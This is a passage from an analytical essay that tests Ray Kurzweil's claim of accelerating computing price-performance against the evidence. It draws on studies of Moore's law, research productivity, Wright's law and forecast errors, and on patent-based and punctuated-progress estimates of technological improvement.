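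But AI chips already include much of this saving. Nvidia's H100, for example, performs about thirty times as many 8-bit operations per second in its neural-network units as it does ordinary 32-bit operations. Multiplying the 8-bit figure by 100 would count that saving twice. Kurzweil's formula also has no jump at 2000, where a hundredfold saving would have appeared if he had added it to the twentieth-century trend. It's unclear how he meant to include the saving in the calculation.

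Whichever way we count, growth is slower than the formula predicts. If every buyer had also switched to numbers half as long between 2023 and 2025, and we counted each shorter operation as a full one, the 2.5-fold increase would become fivefold. The formula predicts an eightfold increase. A hundredfold allowance can cover a forecast that is about six years late, but it doesn't shorten the doubling time.

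### One curve or two

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) is the best statistical test of whether the growth rate ever rose in the way Kurzweil claims. It uses six data series from Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, covering information storage, bandwidth and calculating speed, each with and without an adjustment for cost. Five go back to the nineteenth century. The analysis includes only the points that set a new record, to avoid mixing good machines with bad ones.

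Koh and Magee had fitted straight lines on logarithmic charts, which assumes a constant growth rate. Nagy and colleagues replaced the line with a curve whose shape depends on one number. The curve is an ordinary exponential when that number is zero, but when it is negative, doubling times shrink and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. They also allowed for the tendency of neighbouring points to deviate from the trend in the same direction. The number was negative by a statistically significant margin in all six series, so they rejected a constant exponential for each.

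This is good evidence for part of Kurzweil's claim. Information technology sped up over a century or more, and his critics can't dismiss the bend in the curve as a result of which 49 machines he chose.

The test doesn't single out Kurzweil's double exponential, however. Nagy and colleagues compared it with their flexible curve and with a two-piece exponential, which on a logarithmic scale is two straight lines that meet at a break. They scored each curve on how well it fitted the data, with a penalty for each adjustable parameter. The two-piece exponential beat the flexible curve in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the flexible curve in four. They call the differences much too small for a clear ranking and note that the double exponential might still predict best. All three curves stay close together where there are data and diverge widely afterwards.

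The two-piece version contains only one acceleration. The economist William Nordhaus, whom Nagy and colleagues quote, found "a major break in the trend around World War II" in his own measurements of computer speed. On that account, computing moved from slow to fast growth when electronic machines arrived, and has no tendency to keep speeding up. Nagy and colleagues do not treat the breaks in their fits as technological revolutions, and they consider the two-piece curve a poor basis for prediction because a trend that has changed once can change again.

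The later evidence fits the two-piece version better. Kurzweil's 2024 chart starts in 1939, close to Nordhaus's break, and the trend looks straight from there. If the double exponential had continued, the line should have curved visibly upward by 2023, because under the 2001 formula the doubling time falls from two and a half years to eleven months between 1939 and 2023.

The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson has kept a version of Kurzweil's chart up to date. *Transcending Moore's Law* (Jurvetson, 2009) describes the chart as showing a double exponential that has lasted more than a century, and Jurvetson later extended it to 2016. In a comment, he added an Nvidia graphics card that performed 11 trillion operations per second for $1,200 and found it "perfectly on the line". Kurzweil's printed formula gives about five times as much computing power per dollar for 2016, after adjusting for inflation.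 Jurvetson's mistake is understandable, because the chart covers about eighteen powers of ten and a factor of five takes up only 4 percent of its height. For the same reason, a slowdown in growth would have to last for years before anyone could see it at a glance.

Defenders of the longer curve can reply that recent figures cover a single maturing paradigm, so they understate the long-run trend until the next one arrives. This is a reasonable warning about Epoch AI's three years of data. It's less convincing for 2005 to 2023, when the best price-performance moved from general-purpose processors to graphics processors and then to chips designed for AI. All of these are still integrated circuits, so a more radical replacement could still restore the faster growth, but no hardware sold so far shows this happening.

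If price-performance keeps growing at 49 percent a year, a dollar in 2036 will buy about 54 times as much computing as in 2026. Under Kurzweil's formula, it would buy about 4,500 times as much.

### Tuomi and the meaning of "exponential"

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the innovation researcher Ilkka Tuomi denied that computing had followed an exponential at all. He checked a popular version of Moore's law, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months, against the record. If that had held from Intel's first microprocessor in 1971, an Intel processor in 2000 would have had about 1.4 billion more transistors than it actually did. The real doubling time was about 22 months in the first decade and longer in the next two, with large irregularities throughout.

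Kurzweil prefers to measure the computing power that transistors deliver rather than the transistors themselves, but Tuomi argues that nobody has a consistent way to do that. Intel's processors took somewhat more than three years to double their instructions per second during the 1970s and 1980s, but some instructions do far more work than others. An industry group published standard test programs in 1989 and had to revise them in 1992, partly because manufacturers had learned to tune their software to the tests. Price changes are also hard to measure. The median desktop computer cost about as much in 1999 as in 1978, so the gain came entirely from better quality, and economists have to decide how much each improvement is worth.

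Kurzweil replied with an example from his own life, which Rieber quotes in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*. In 1967, he used a computer at MIT that cost several million dollars and ran a quarter of a million instructions per second. He had recently paid $2,000 for one that ran a billion per second. If Tuomi were right, Kurzweil wrote, these machines "never really existed". He accused Tuomi of trying to prove that the world of information technology was linear.

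The example is good evidence that computing became vastly cheaper. If the MIT machine cost $3 million, price-performance doubled about every seventeen months on average between 1967 and 2003. But Rieber and her co-author point out that Tuomi hadn't claimed progress was linear. He used "exponential" strictly, to mean growth at a constant percentage, while Kurzweil used it loosely for any very large and fairly steady increase. Comparing two machines gives an average growth rate but can't show whether the rate was constant, rising or falling.

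Tuomi's doubts about measurement are more damaging over short periods than over long ones. If the measure of computing power is wrong by a factor of ten at one end of a century with sixty doublings, the average doubling time changes by only about a month. Over a decade, the same error can turn a doubling time of twelve months into eighteen. The long exponential trend therefore holds despite his criticism, but Kurzweil's claim that the doubling time fell to one year by 2001 depends on the kind of short-run comparison that Tuomi distrusts.

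The growth rate also depends on which component is measured. In 2005, Kurzweil wrote that every aspect of information technology was growing exponentially, and he projected processor clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second, up to 2016. Rieber reports that the exponential growth of clock speed had already ended in 2004. Designers instead put several processors on one chip, and computations per dollar continued to grow exponentially. The capacity of a standard memory chip had quadrupled every three years for two decades, but from 1998 it doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once. Programs that need a lot of memory therefore gained less from each dollar than the price-performance of processors would suggest.

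### Slumps, war and export rules

Jurvetson argues that changes in spending have not altered Kurzweil's curve, although they should have if money drives it. He calls the pace of innovation "exogenous to the economy", meaning that it doesn't depend on economic conditions. Computer companies' sales and profits fluctuated sharply, but the Great Depression, the world wars and later recessions made no meaningful difference to the long-term trend.

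If Jurvetson is right, that counts against Kurzweil's model, which makes the growth rate proportional to spending. A slump that halved spending should have halved growth. But the chart may be too coarse to show such a slowdown, because it has few machines from the 1930s and a pause of two or three years would be hard to see on a scale spanning eighteen powers of ten. The war is also a doubtful example of uninterrupted growth, since Nordhaus found his one major break there.

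Tuomi found that instructions per second on Intel's processors stopped rising for about three and a half years from 1982. During those years customers ordered far more chips than they turned out to need. When orders collapsed in late 1984, the industry had too many factories, and Intel shed a third of its workforce. Tuomi concludes that by 1985 demand for chips was no longer unlimited. The slump can't fully explain the pause, which began two years before it. Growth later resumed, so the episode appears as a small step on a long chart.

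Government restrictions have had a similarly small effect so far. Nvidia designed a weaker AI chip, the H20, for customers in China to comply with American export rules. In early 2025, the H20 delivered about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100, according to Epoch AI. Buyers spent $4.4 billion on it in one quarter, about a tenth of all spending on the chips in the data. Without the H20, average performance per dollar that quarter would have been about 9 percent higher, less than three months of growth at the current rate.

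Nvidia's profit margin probably makes a larger difference. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e gave 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google pays only manufacturing costs and its suppliers' margins, while Nvidia's customers pay the market price. Most of the money still went to Nvidia. Kurzweil's speech-recognition firm had to pass its improvements on to customers because its rivals were close behind. Nvidia has more demand and less competition, so it can keep more of the gain, which makes the price-performance curve flatter than the engineering alone would.

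## Moore's law and the money that sustains it

Computing power per dollar has grown since the 1960s largely because manufacturers have put more and more components on each integrated circuit, or chip. Moore's law describes this growth in components per chip, and it began as a calculation about cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore asked how many components a chip should have to make each component as cheap as possible. Moore was then director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel.

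Adding components to a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and package over more of them, but it also raises the chance that a defect will ruin the whole chip. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975. His trend line rested on five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. He saw no fundamental obstacle to reducing defects, and thought manufacturers would do so as far as it made economic sense.

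Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke the growth down by source. Components per chip had increased about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, a combined factor of 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer design that wasted less of the chip's surface. A new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, wasted so little space that Moore expected at most another factor of four from better design. Larger chips and finer lines alone would have doubled the count about every 21 months, and he forecast a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

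Charge-coupled memories then failed commercially because natural background radiation disturbed them, and the slowdown came almost at once. In a historical study of the law, Mollick (2006) concludes that "Moore's law" is really several laws, which replaced one another as the industry changed. For memory chips sold between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, he calculates a doubling time of 26 months. He also finds that Moore's 1975 chart includes no chips from 1965 to 1968, because none came close to the technical limit. Robert Noyce, Intel's other founder, reprinted the chart in two magazines in 1977 without explaining the gap, so the growth looked more regular than it had been.

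### Expectations or evolution

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil quotes Randy Isaac, head of basic science at IBM, who called Moore's law "a set of industry expectations and goals". Kurzweil regards the law as one manifestation of a deeper process, the evolution of technology. If Isaac is right, the growth rate is partly a choice, and firms with other goals or less money might have produced a different one. Particular goals matter little if Kurzweil is right, because the process would have continued by another route.

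Expectations can hold an industry to a schedule because a new generation of chips takes years to prepare. The chip maker needs finer printing equipment, purer materials and new design software at the same time, and each supplier has to start work long before the first sale. From the 1990s, the industry shared roadmaps that listed what each future generation would need and when. Customers also planned ahead. Memory makers typically released a chip with four times the capacity every two to three years, and a large share of buyers upgraded each time.

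Fear of falling behind also helped sustain Moore's law, as the race to sell the 64K memory chip shows. This chip stored about 64,000 bits and followed the 16K generation. Most American manufacturers introduced new designs and processes early to get a head start on the generation after the 64K, and ran into delays. Japanese firms enlarged their proven 16K designs and reached the market almost two years sooner. Costs fell quickly as output rose, so the first sellers could cut prices before their rivals had anything to sell. By 1983, Japanese firms held three-quarters of the world market for this type of memory.

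Mollick argues that in earlier years the American delays would have postponed the whole generation and flattened the curve, but foreign competition prevented that. This supports Kurzweil's view that competition drives progress, although the Japanese firms also had government help. Between 1976 and 1979, the state paid about $250 million, or 40 percent of the cost, towards a joint research programme for five electronics companies. The outcome also supports the cultural objection in one respect, because the firms that attempted the larger technical step fared badly in the market. In Mollick's account, companies suffered if they innovated either more slowly or faster than the curve.

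Isaac's explanation can't be complete, since computing improved for decades before there was a Moore's law to aim at. Expectations also can't make an unworkable device work, as the charge-coupled memories showed. Most plausibly, planning and competition determined which growth rate the industry achieved within the limits set by physics and engineering. Jim Gray made a similar point in his Turing Award lecture, *What Next?* (1999), writing that the industry had sustained the doubling by inventing its way round each barrier, and that growth would "stop tomorrow" if it stopped innovating.

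### Factories and the firms that can afford them

Keeping up with Moore's law has become very expensive. Nagy and colleagues quote a 2004 remark by Jurvetson that the cost of a chip factory was doubling every three years, a trend known as Moore's second law. That is growth of 26 percent a year. Unless sales of the most advanced chips grow as fast, the market can support fewer and fewer of the newest factories.

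Seven firms were making the 16K memory chip in 1977. In 2026, only Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese company TSMC are bringing the newest generation of processors into mass production, according to LaPedus in *Foundryecosystem Report*. The comparison is rough because memory and processors are separate markets. Rapidus, a Japanese firm trying to join them, is still years behind TSMC, according to the trade site SemiWiki.

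TSMC makes chips that other companies design. It spent $40.9 billion on factories and equipment in 2025 and budgeted $52 to $56 billion for 2026, according to Silicon Wire's *TSMC's $56 Billion Year*. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reports that the company built or converted nine factory sections a year in 2025 and 2026, up from an earlier average of four.

Customers are paying for most of this. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) forecast that worldwide sales of contract chip manufacturing would grow 29 percent that year to $253.3 billion, after growing 22 percent in 2025. Sales are rising about as fast as factory costs under Moore's second law, and much of the new demand comes from AI.

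Governments also provide some of the money. In 1965, Moore wrote that integrated circuits were already almost mandatory in new military systems, and that the military was almost the only buyer of some kinds. More recently, the United States has subsidised domestic chip factories. Silicon Wire's *TSMC Arizona Turns Profitable* puts federal support for TSMC's Arizona site at $11.6 billion, about 18 percent of a $65 billion investment, and concludes that TSMC would probably have built the first factory without it.

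The commercial reason for making transistors smaller has also changed. Moore recommended putting more components on each chip because that made each component cheaper. The consultancy Creative Strategies argues in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* that the newest processes no longer generally lower costs, and that buyers pay a premium for them because AI systems built from the chips are so valuable. It thinks the industry would have hit a much harder limit without AI. This is one firm's judgement, but it implies that progress at the frontier now depends heavily on a single use. The frontier is also fragile because only three firms work at it. Before Japanese competition, difficulties at a few firms could delay a whole generation of memory chips, and a problem common to all three leaders could delay processors in the same way.

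### Eighteen times as many researchers

The research behind each generation has grown as well. To measure this growth, the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. For conglomerates, they used patents to estimate how much of the spending went on semiconductors. They then divided the total by the average income of American men with a university degree to get the number of skilled people the money could have hired.

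The number of researchers working to improve chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 6.8 percent a year, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling roughly every two years. Each doubling therefore took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) gave the figure as "more than 18 times" in the *American Economic Review*. If the growth rate of transistor counts were proportional to research effort, as in Kurzweil's model, it should have risen 18-fold too.

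The size of the increase depends on whose spending counts. If each firm's research is weighted by the share of its patents that are in semiconductors, the increase falls to 8-fold. This matters for Intel, where that share fell from 75 percent in 1970 to 8 percent in 2010. Counting only Intel and its rival AMD gives 352-fold, but Intel accounted for just 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971, so this mostly reflects the growth of one company. Duplicated work could also distort the figure, since twice as many researchers may not produce twice as many separate ideas. When Bloom and colleagues allowed for this, research productivity still fell by 5.1 percent a year.

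Critics have also questioned what the study means by an idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, point out that if each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes the related objection that after some 25 doublings, the next one takes a chip from 32 million times its original density to 64 million, so it's hardly surprising that it needs more people than the first did.

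These critics are right that the study doesn't show engineers becoming less inventive. But Kurzweil's claim is about exponential growth, so a percentage is the right unit for testing it. Bloom and colleagues suggest that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title for their paper.

Guzey and colleagues also show how the 18-fold increase could disappear. They start from the 8-fold estimate and halve it, assuming that much semiconductor research now concerns other products, such as solar cells and sensors. They then suppose that the most talented engineers moved into software, leaving researchers who each produce a quarter as many ideas, and that ageing firms became half as effective. Together, these assumptions would mean that ideas for chips had become twice as easy to find. Guzey and colleagues offer this as a robustness test and think it implausible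 that the effort per doubling stayed constant.

Their last two assumptions, weaker talent and slower firms, would not help Kurzweil much, because the industry still had to pay for the rising effort whatever the explanation. They do leave room for a recovery, since better firms could replace worse ones. The research blog Nintil suggested that Intel might be distorting the result. Intel's research spending rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015 and AMD's only 2.4-fold, yet AMD's processors improved much faster afterward. But AMD relies on TSMC to make its chips, and when Nintil counted only TSMC and the equipment makers, effort still rose about 8-fold between 1995 and 2015. TSMC was a young company in 1995, which probably exaggerates the increase, but Nintil found no plausible choice of firms that made research productivity constant.

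### Kurzweil's model with diminishing returns

Kurzweil's model needs only one change to take account of this. He assumed that V, the computing power a dollar buys, is proportional to W, the knowledge of how to build computers. Suppose instead that

V = W^b, with b below 1.

Each advance is now harder than the last. If b is 0.8, doubling V takes 2.4 times as much knowledge. The rest of the model stays the same, so in suitable units knowledge still grows at a rate of N × V, where N is annual spending on computation.

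Replacing V with W^b makes the rate of increase of W equal to N × W^b. If the initial stock of knowledge is small, the solution is

V = ((1 − b) × S)^(b/(1 − b)),

where S is all the money spent so far. Computing power per dollar then depends only on total spending to date. With b at 0.8, V is proportional to the fourth power of that total.

If annual spending stays flat, total spending grows linearly and V grows as a power of time, which is slower than any exponential. With b at 0.8, V grows as t⁴ and its growth rate is 4/t, which is 40 percent a year in year 10 and 10 percent in year 40.

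If spending grows at a steady rate k, the total soon grows at the same rate, and V grows exponentially at

k × b/(1 − b).

For b = 0.8 and k = 7 percent, the growth rate is 28 percent a year. Both rates are continuously compounded, so 28 percent means a gain of about 32 percent over a full year. In Kurzweil's version, b is exactly 1, and the same steady growth in spending gives a double exponential. If b is even slightly below 1, the growth rate does not keep rising.

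The table shows what happens if spending has been growing at 7 percent a year and then levels off.

| Years after spending levels off | Growth rate of V | Doubling time | Total gain in V | Gain if spending had kept growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 2.5 years | – | – |
| 10 | 16% | 4.2 years | 8-fold | 16-fold |
| 20 | 12% | 5.9 years | 33-fold | 270-fold |
| 30 | 9% | 7.7 years | 92-fold | 4,400-fold |

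Exponential growth would end if spending merely stopped growing, even if it never fell. The doubling time would lengthen gradually, so there would be no sudden break to notice. Lasting friction of this kind does the most damage to a long forecast, and it can arise without any hostility to technology if investors decide that the next budget increase isn't worth it.

The estimates for chips correspond to a value of b of about 0.83. With research effort growing at 6.8 percent a year, the formula gives growth of 34 percent, close to the 35 percent that Bloom and colleagues use for a two-year doubling. This match is not independent confirmation, because they calculated the strength of diminishing returns from the same growth rates. Their figures also concern transistors and research staff, whereas Kurzweil's model uses computing power per dollar and total spending on computation. Still, they found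 much weaker diminishing returns in chips than in nearly all their other cases. They suggest that research effort rose so quickly because demand for better chips made the extra research worth paying for.

### The forecast that Moore's law would end by 2019

Kurzweil never expected Moore's law to last. In 2001 he wrote that it would "die a dignified death no later than the year 2019", when the features of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. He expected three-dimensional circuits to follow and mentioned carbon nanotubes, which already worked in laboratories, as a way to build them. He estimated one cubic inch of nanotube circuits would have a million times the computing power of a brain.

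Transistors continued to shrink after 2019. According to TechInsights, Intel and Samsung both brought chips of the "2-nanometre" generation to market in early 2026, with TSMC's first expected in the third quarter. The name doesn't give the size of any part, and the narrowest printed lines are still dozens of atoms wide. Others before Kurzweil had also written off a method too early. In the late 1970s, many in the industry expected photolithography, which prints circuits with light, to become useless by the mid-1980s, and some firms developed costly alternatives. But manufacturers improved photolithography and still use it.

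Whether Moore's law has ended depends on which version we test. The number of transistors on a chip is still rising, though the most striking examples can mislead. Live Science's *Science history* cites a 2024 chip with 4 trillion transistors, but that chip, made by Cerebras, takes up most of a silicon wafer from which other firms would cut dozens of processors. Intel's *Press Kit* defines the law as a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost". If Creative Strategies is right that the economic version had weakened before the AI boom, Kurzweil's date was fairly accurate for the version closest to Moore's original argument.

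His forecast of three-dimensional circuits was partly right. Makers of flash memory now build storage cells in more than two hundred layers, and TSMC stacks finished chips. Transistors have also become more three-dimensional. The previous generation had an upright fin, while the newest has a gate, which switches the current, that surrounds the channel on all sides. BCG expected most manufacturers to have made this change by 2026.

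But these techniques extend the silicon integrated circuit rather than replace it. Stacking two finished processors costs at least as much as making both, whereas making transistors smaller put more of them on the same area of silicon. None of the three leading firms makes its processors from nanotubes. So far, the industry has mostly spent more to improve the old paradigm rather than move to a new one.

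The way firms pay for research may help to explain this. Gray estimated in 1999 that the computer industry spent only about 1 percent of its research and development money on long-term work unconnected to a planned product. Other companies may also profit from the work a company pays for. AT&T invented the transistor, but Gray notes that the main commercial benefits of research like this went to other companies, including Intel. He therefore wanted governments to pay for more long-term research in universities, even though the industry was already earning a trillion dollars a year.

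## Rates of improvement across many technologies

Computer chips have improved unusually fast and attracted unusually large research budgets, so we can't judge from their history whether exponential growth is normal. Several research groups have therefore collected records for dozens of technologies, from beer to optical fibre, and analysed them by the same methods. Their results provide evidence on how common exponential improvement is, how much the rates differ, and whether the rates themselves tend to rise.

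### Moore's law against Wright's law

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected data on the production and inflation-adjusted unit cost of 62 technologies over periods of 10 to 39 years. They included every technology for which they could find complete records, which probably favours products that sold well, since people tend to keep good records of those.

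They used the data to compare several rules for forecasting costs. In its general form, Moore's law makes cost fall by a constant percentage each year:

cost = B × e^(−mt),

where t is time in years, m is the rate of decline and B is a constant. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 from the costs of aeroplanes, depends on experience instead:

cost = B × x^(−w),

where x is cumulative production, meaning every unit made so far. Each doubling of x then cuts the cost by the same percentage. If w is 0.32, for example, each doubling cuts it by 20 percent.

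Whether technologies follow Moore's law or Wright's law matters for the objection from culture. Under Moore's law, cost falls over time regardless of how much people buy, but under Wright's law, buyers who refuse a product or regulators who limit its production also slow its improvement.

To compare the rules, Nagy and colleagues fitted each one to the data available in each past year and forecast the years that followed. They dropped one rule, which combined time with cumulative production, because it forecast badly despite fitting past data well. Wright's law was the most accurate of the remaining five, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. For all five, a typical ten-year forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 and a typical twenty-year forecast by a factor of nearly 3.

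Devendra Sahal had explained in 1979 why the two laws might perform so similarly. Suppose cumulative production also grows exponentially, so that x = A × e^(gt). Then t = ln(x/A)/g, and putting this into Moore's law gives

cost = B × (x/A)^(−m/g),

which is Wright's law with w = m/g. If a product's cost falls by 10 percent a year and its cumulative production doubles every three years, each doubling comes with a 27 percent fall in cost. The data can't show whether the passing years or the extra production caused it. Nagy and colleagues found that production did grow roughly exponentially in almost every case, and that the measured values of w were close to m/g.

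*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a later comparison, gave much the same result. Wright's law forecast only slightly better than Moore's, and the two usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts. To tell the two laws apart, researchers need technologies whose production stopped growing at a steady rate, and Nagy and colleagues had too few of these.

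In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016) used patents instead of production to measure effort. Performance grew close to exponentially with time in all 28 technologies they studied, but in nine of them it was only weakly related to the number of patents. In a 2014 working paper with the same title, they concluded that Moore's law better describes long-term progress across many designs, while experience curves may suit a single design made in one factory.

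This is some evidence against a simple link between effort and progress. But patents measure effort poorly, partly because firms keep some inventions secret. A good fit with time also doesn't show that progress would continue without customers. Annual production rarely fell by much in the data Nagy and colleagues used, so they had little chance to observe what happens when a market shrinks.

### How forecast errors grow

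Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated falling costs as a random walk with drift. If y is the natural logarithm of cost, then

this year's y = last year's y + μ + a random shock.

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and it is negative when costs fall. Shocks are permanent in this model. If a shortage raises a price by 20 percent, the next forecast starts from the higher price, with no expected return to the old trend.

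The expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, based on m past yearly changes, is approximately

K² × (τ + τ²/m),

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The τ term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The τ²/m term comes from errors in the estimated drift, which matter more the further ahead we look.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, using only six years of data to forecast up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks in neighbouring years tend to push costs in the same direction, so they cancel out less than independent shocks would. Farmer and Lafond added a correction for this correlation.

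Their forecast for solar modules shows how wide the resulting range can be. A module cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. The previous 33 yearly changes gave a drift of −0.10, or a fall of about 10 percent a year, and a K of 0.15. For 2030, seventeen years ahead, the central forecast is

0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) = $0.15 per watt.

The simple formula gives a squared error of 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33) = 0.58, and the correction raises it to 1.07. The square root of 1.07, about 1.03, is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the price. One standard deviation therefore multiplies or divides the price by about 2.8, and two by about 7.9. The table shows the same calculation for two earlier years.

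| Year | Central forecast per watt | Range with 68 percent probability | Range with 95 percent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.31–0.80 | $0.19–1.28 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.15–0.62 | $0.07–1.29 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.05–0.42 | $0.02–1.18 |

Modules had improved steadily for a third of a century, but they still had about a 5 percent chance of costing more in 2030 than in 2013. A single line extended across a logarithmic chart does not show this uncertainty. Technologies that improve faster also tend to have larger yearly shocks, which makes their progress harder to forecast.

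The tests partly support Kurzweil. Trends sometimes break, but rarely and mildly enough that extrapolation is still useful. However, the tests do not support a general acceleration. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to eleven years ahead. Over longer periods, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast, whereas rising growth rates would have made them fall faster. Few of the records cover such long periods, so the evidence of a slowdown is weak.

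The model may also look more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond removed 13 of their original 66 technologies, including corn, petrol and nuclear electricity, because they showed no statistically clear improvement over their full records. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which ones to remove.

### From hybrid corn to optical fibre

Cost is only one measure of progress. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, recommend measuring what buyers care about, such as watts per dollar for solar panels. Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, give growth rates on such measures. For each technology, they fitted a straight line to the record-setting points on a logarithmic chart, using data from after 1976 where the series was long enough.

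The table shows the technology that improves most slowly, one from the middle of the ranking, and the one that improves fastest. The thirty-year gains are what each technology would achieve if its rate of improvement stayed constant.

| Technology | Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time | Gain over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | Bushels per acre | 1.2% | 58 years | 1.4-fold |
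| Capacitors | Energy stored per kilogram | 16% | 4.7 years | 80-fold |
| Optical fibre | Bandwidth times distance, per dollar | 92% | 13 months | 300 million-fold |

All three improve exponentially, but with very different practical effects. Corn yields could take a farmer's whole career to double, while the performance of optical fibre doubled almost every year. The fibre data cover only 1988 to 2002, so the thirty-year gain is purely illustrative.

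The straight lines fit well, explaining between 73 and 99 percent of the variation in the logarithm of performance. But some of the series have only five to seven points, and a straight line can fit a short, steeply rising series well even if the growth rate is changing. These fits therefore can't rule out a gradual acceleration.

Farmer and Lafond's cost data show an even sharper divide. The costs of transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing fell by between 30 and 57 percent a year. The costs of the other 48 improving technologies, most of them chemicals, fell by no more than about 11 percent a year.

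One likely reason for the divide is that engineers can improve one part of an information device without disturbing the rest. A bit carries the same information however little energy it uses, so designers can keep shrinking the parts. A motor or engine has to deliver a useful amount of power, and its parts must withstand the heat and forces this creates, so changing one part often requires changing others.

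### Estimates from patents for almost everything

Long performance records exist for only a small share of technologies. Benson and Magee therefore looked for signs of fast improvement in patents, which cover far more technologies. Across the 28 they studied, a technology's improvement rate correlated at 0.76 with how often later patents cited its patents within three years of publication.

Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Christopher Magee extended this approach in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), which sorts American patents into 1,757 technologies. Each technology is a group of inventions that perform the same function using the same scientific principles. The paper estimates each technology's rate of improvement from how central its patents are in the citation network. A patent is central, roughly, if many chains of citations pass through it.

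According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, estimated rates of improvement range from 2 percent a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, which doubles performance in 35 years, to 216 percent for a group of systems that exchange information over several channels, which doubles it in about seven months. More than 80 percent of the technologies improve by less than 25 percent a year. Integrated circuits improve by 42 percent a year, and the technologies that improve faster are mostly software and algorithms. The number of patents in a field was a poor predictor of how fast it improved.

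Even technologies that improve slowly compared with others can make large gains over decades. At 25 percent a year, a technology improves twofold every 3.1 years and about 800-fold in thirty years. At 10 percent a year, it still improves 17-fold over that time.

In Triulzi and Magee's data, the patent estimate is within a factor of two of the measured rate of improvement for 21 of 30 technologies. It is four times too high for hybrid corn and three times too high for electronic computation. The method therefore separates broad groups of fast and slow technologies well, but it is unreliable for any single technology.

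The fastest estimates are the hardest to check. Singh told MIT News that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured the performance of software over long periods. The estimated rate of 216 percent a year is far above the highest measured rate, 92 percent for optical fibre, so the method extrapolates beyond its supporting data. It's reasonable to conclude that software improves quickly, but not that its performance triples every year.

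### Jumps behind the smooth curves

Newer research suggests that the smooth curves often consist of sudden jumps. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) studied 1.74 million electronic components listed by two distributors. For each capability, such as the speed of a memory chip, they tracked the level that only the top 1 percent of each year's products exceeded. They counted a substantial advance whenever the record for this level rose by more than about 26 percent.

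In a detailed sample of 29 capabilities, 49 of the 63 periods of substantial advance lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year accounted for 79 percent of the total improvement on average. The method exaggerates this pattern somewhat, because a component that improved by a steady 20 percent a year would never register an advance, and a window that must start with a big jump will tend to have smaller gains afterwards.

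*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) describes similar stops and starts in other fields, including lap speeds on 41 Formula 1 circuits between 1996 and 2024. A few flat years are therefore weak evidence that exponential growth has ended, and a sudden jump, like the one from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, is weak evidence that growth has sped up.

M'Hamdi and Jeong also tested whether market conditions help to predict the next advance. In a wider sample of 204 capabilities, they added twenty indicators, including competition between manufacturers, to a simple forecast based on past progress. Adding the indicators made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years. This is weak evidence against Kurzweil's view that competition drives improvement, because the data contain no prices or sales. The study calculated a manufacturer's market share from its share of catalogue listings, which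 is a poor measure of how hard firms were competing for customers.

More elaborate forecasting methods have not clearly replaced simple ones. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) review 25 studies of trend extrapolation and write that no method is generally accepted as the best. They think researchers need more evidence before preferring newer machine-learning hybrids over growth curves and time-series models, which remain popular.

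### What counts as an information technology

Steady exponential improvement is therefore common, but its rate varies widely, and information technologies are mostly among the fastest to improve. None of these surveys shows growth rates rising across technology as a whole. The best evidence of rising rates comes from the century-long records of information technology that Nagy and colleagues analysed in 2011.

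Kurzweil can accept most of this because, as he told Modis, his law covers only information technologies. He adds that other fields become information technologies over time. He thinks medicine becomes one as researchers learn to read genes as data, reprogram them and test treatments in computer simulations.

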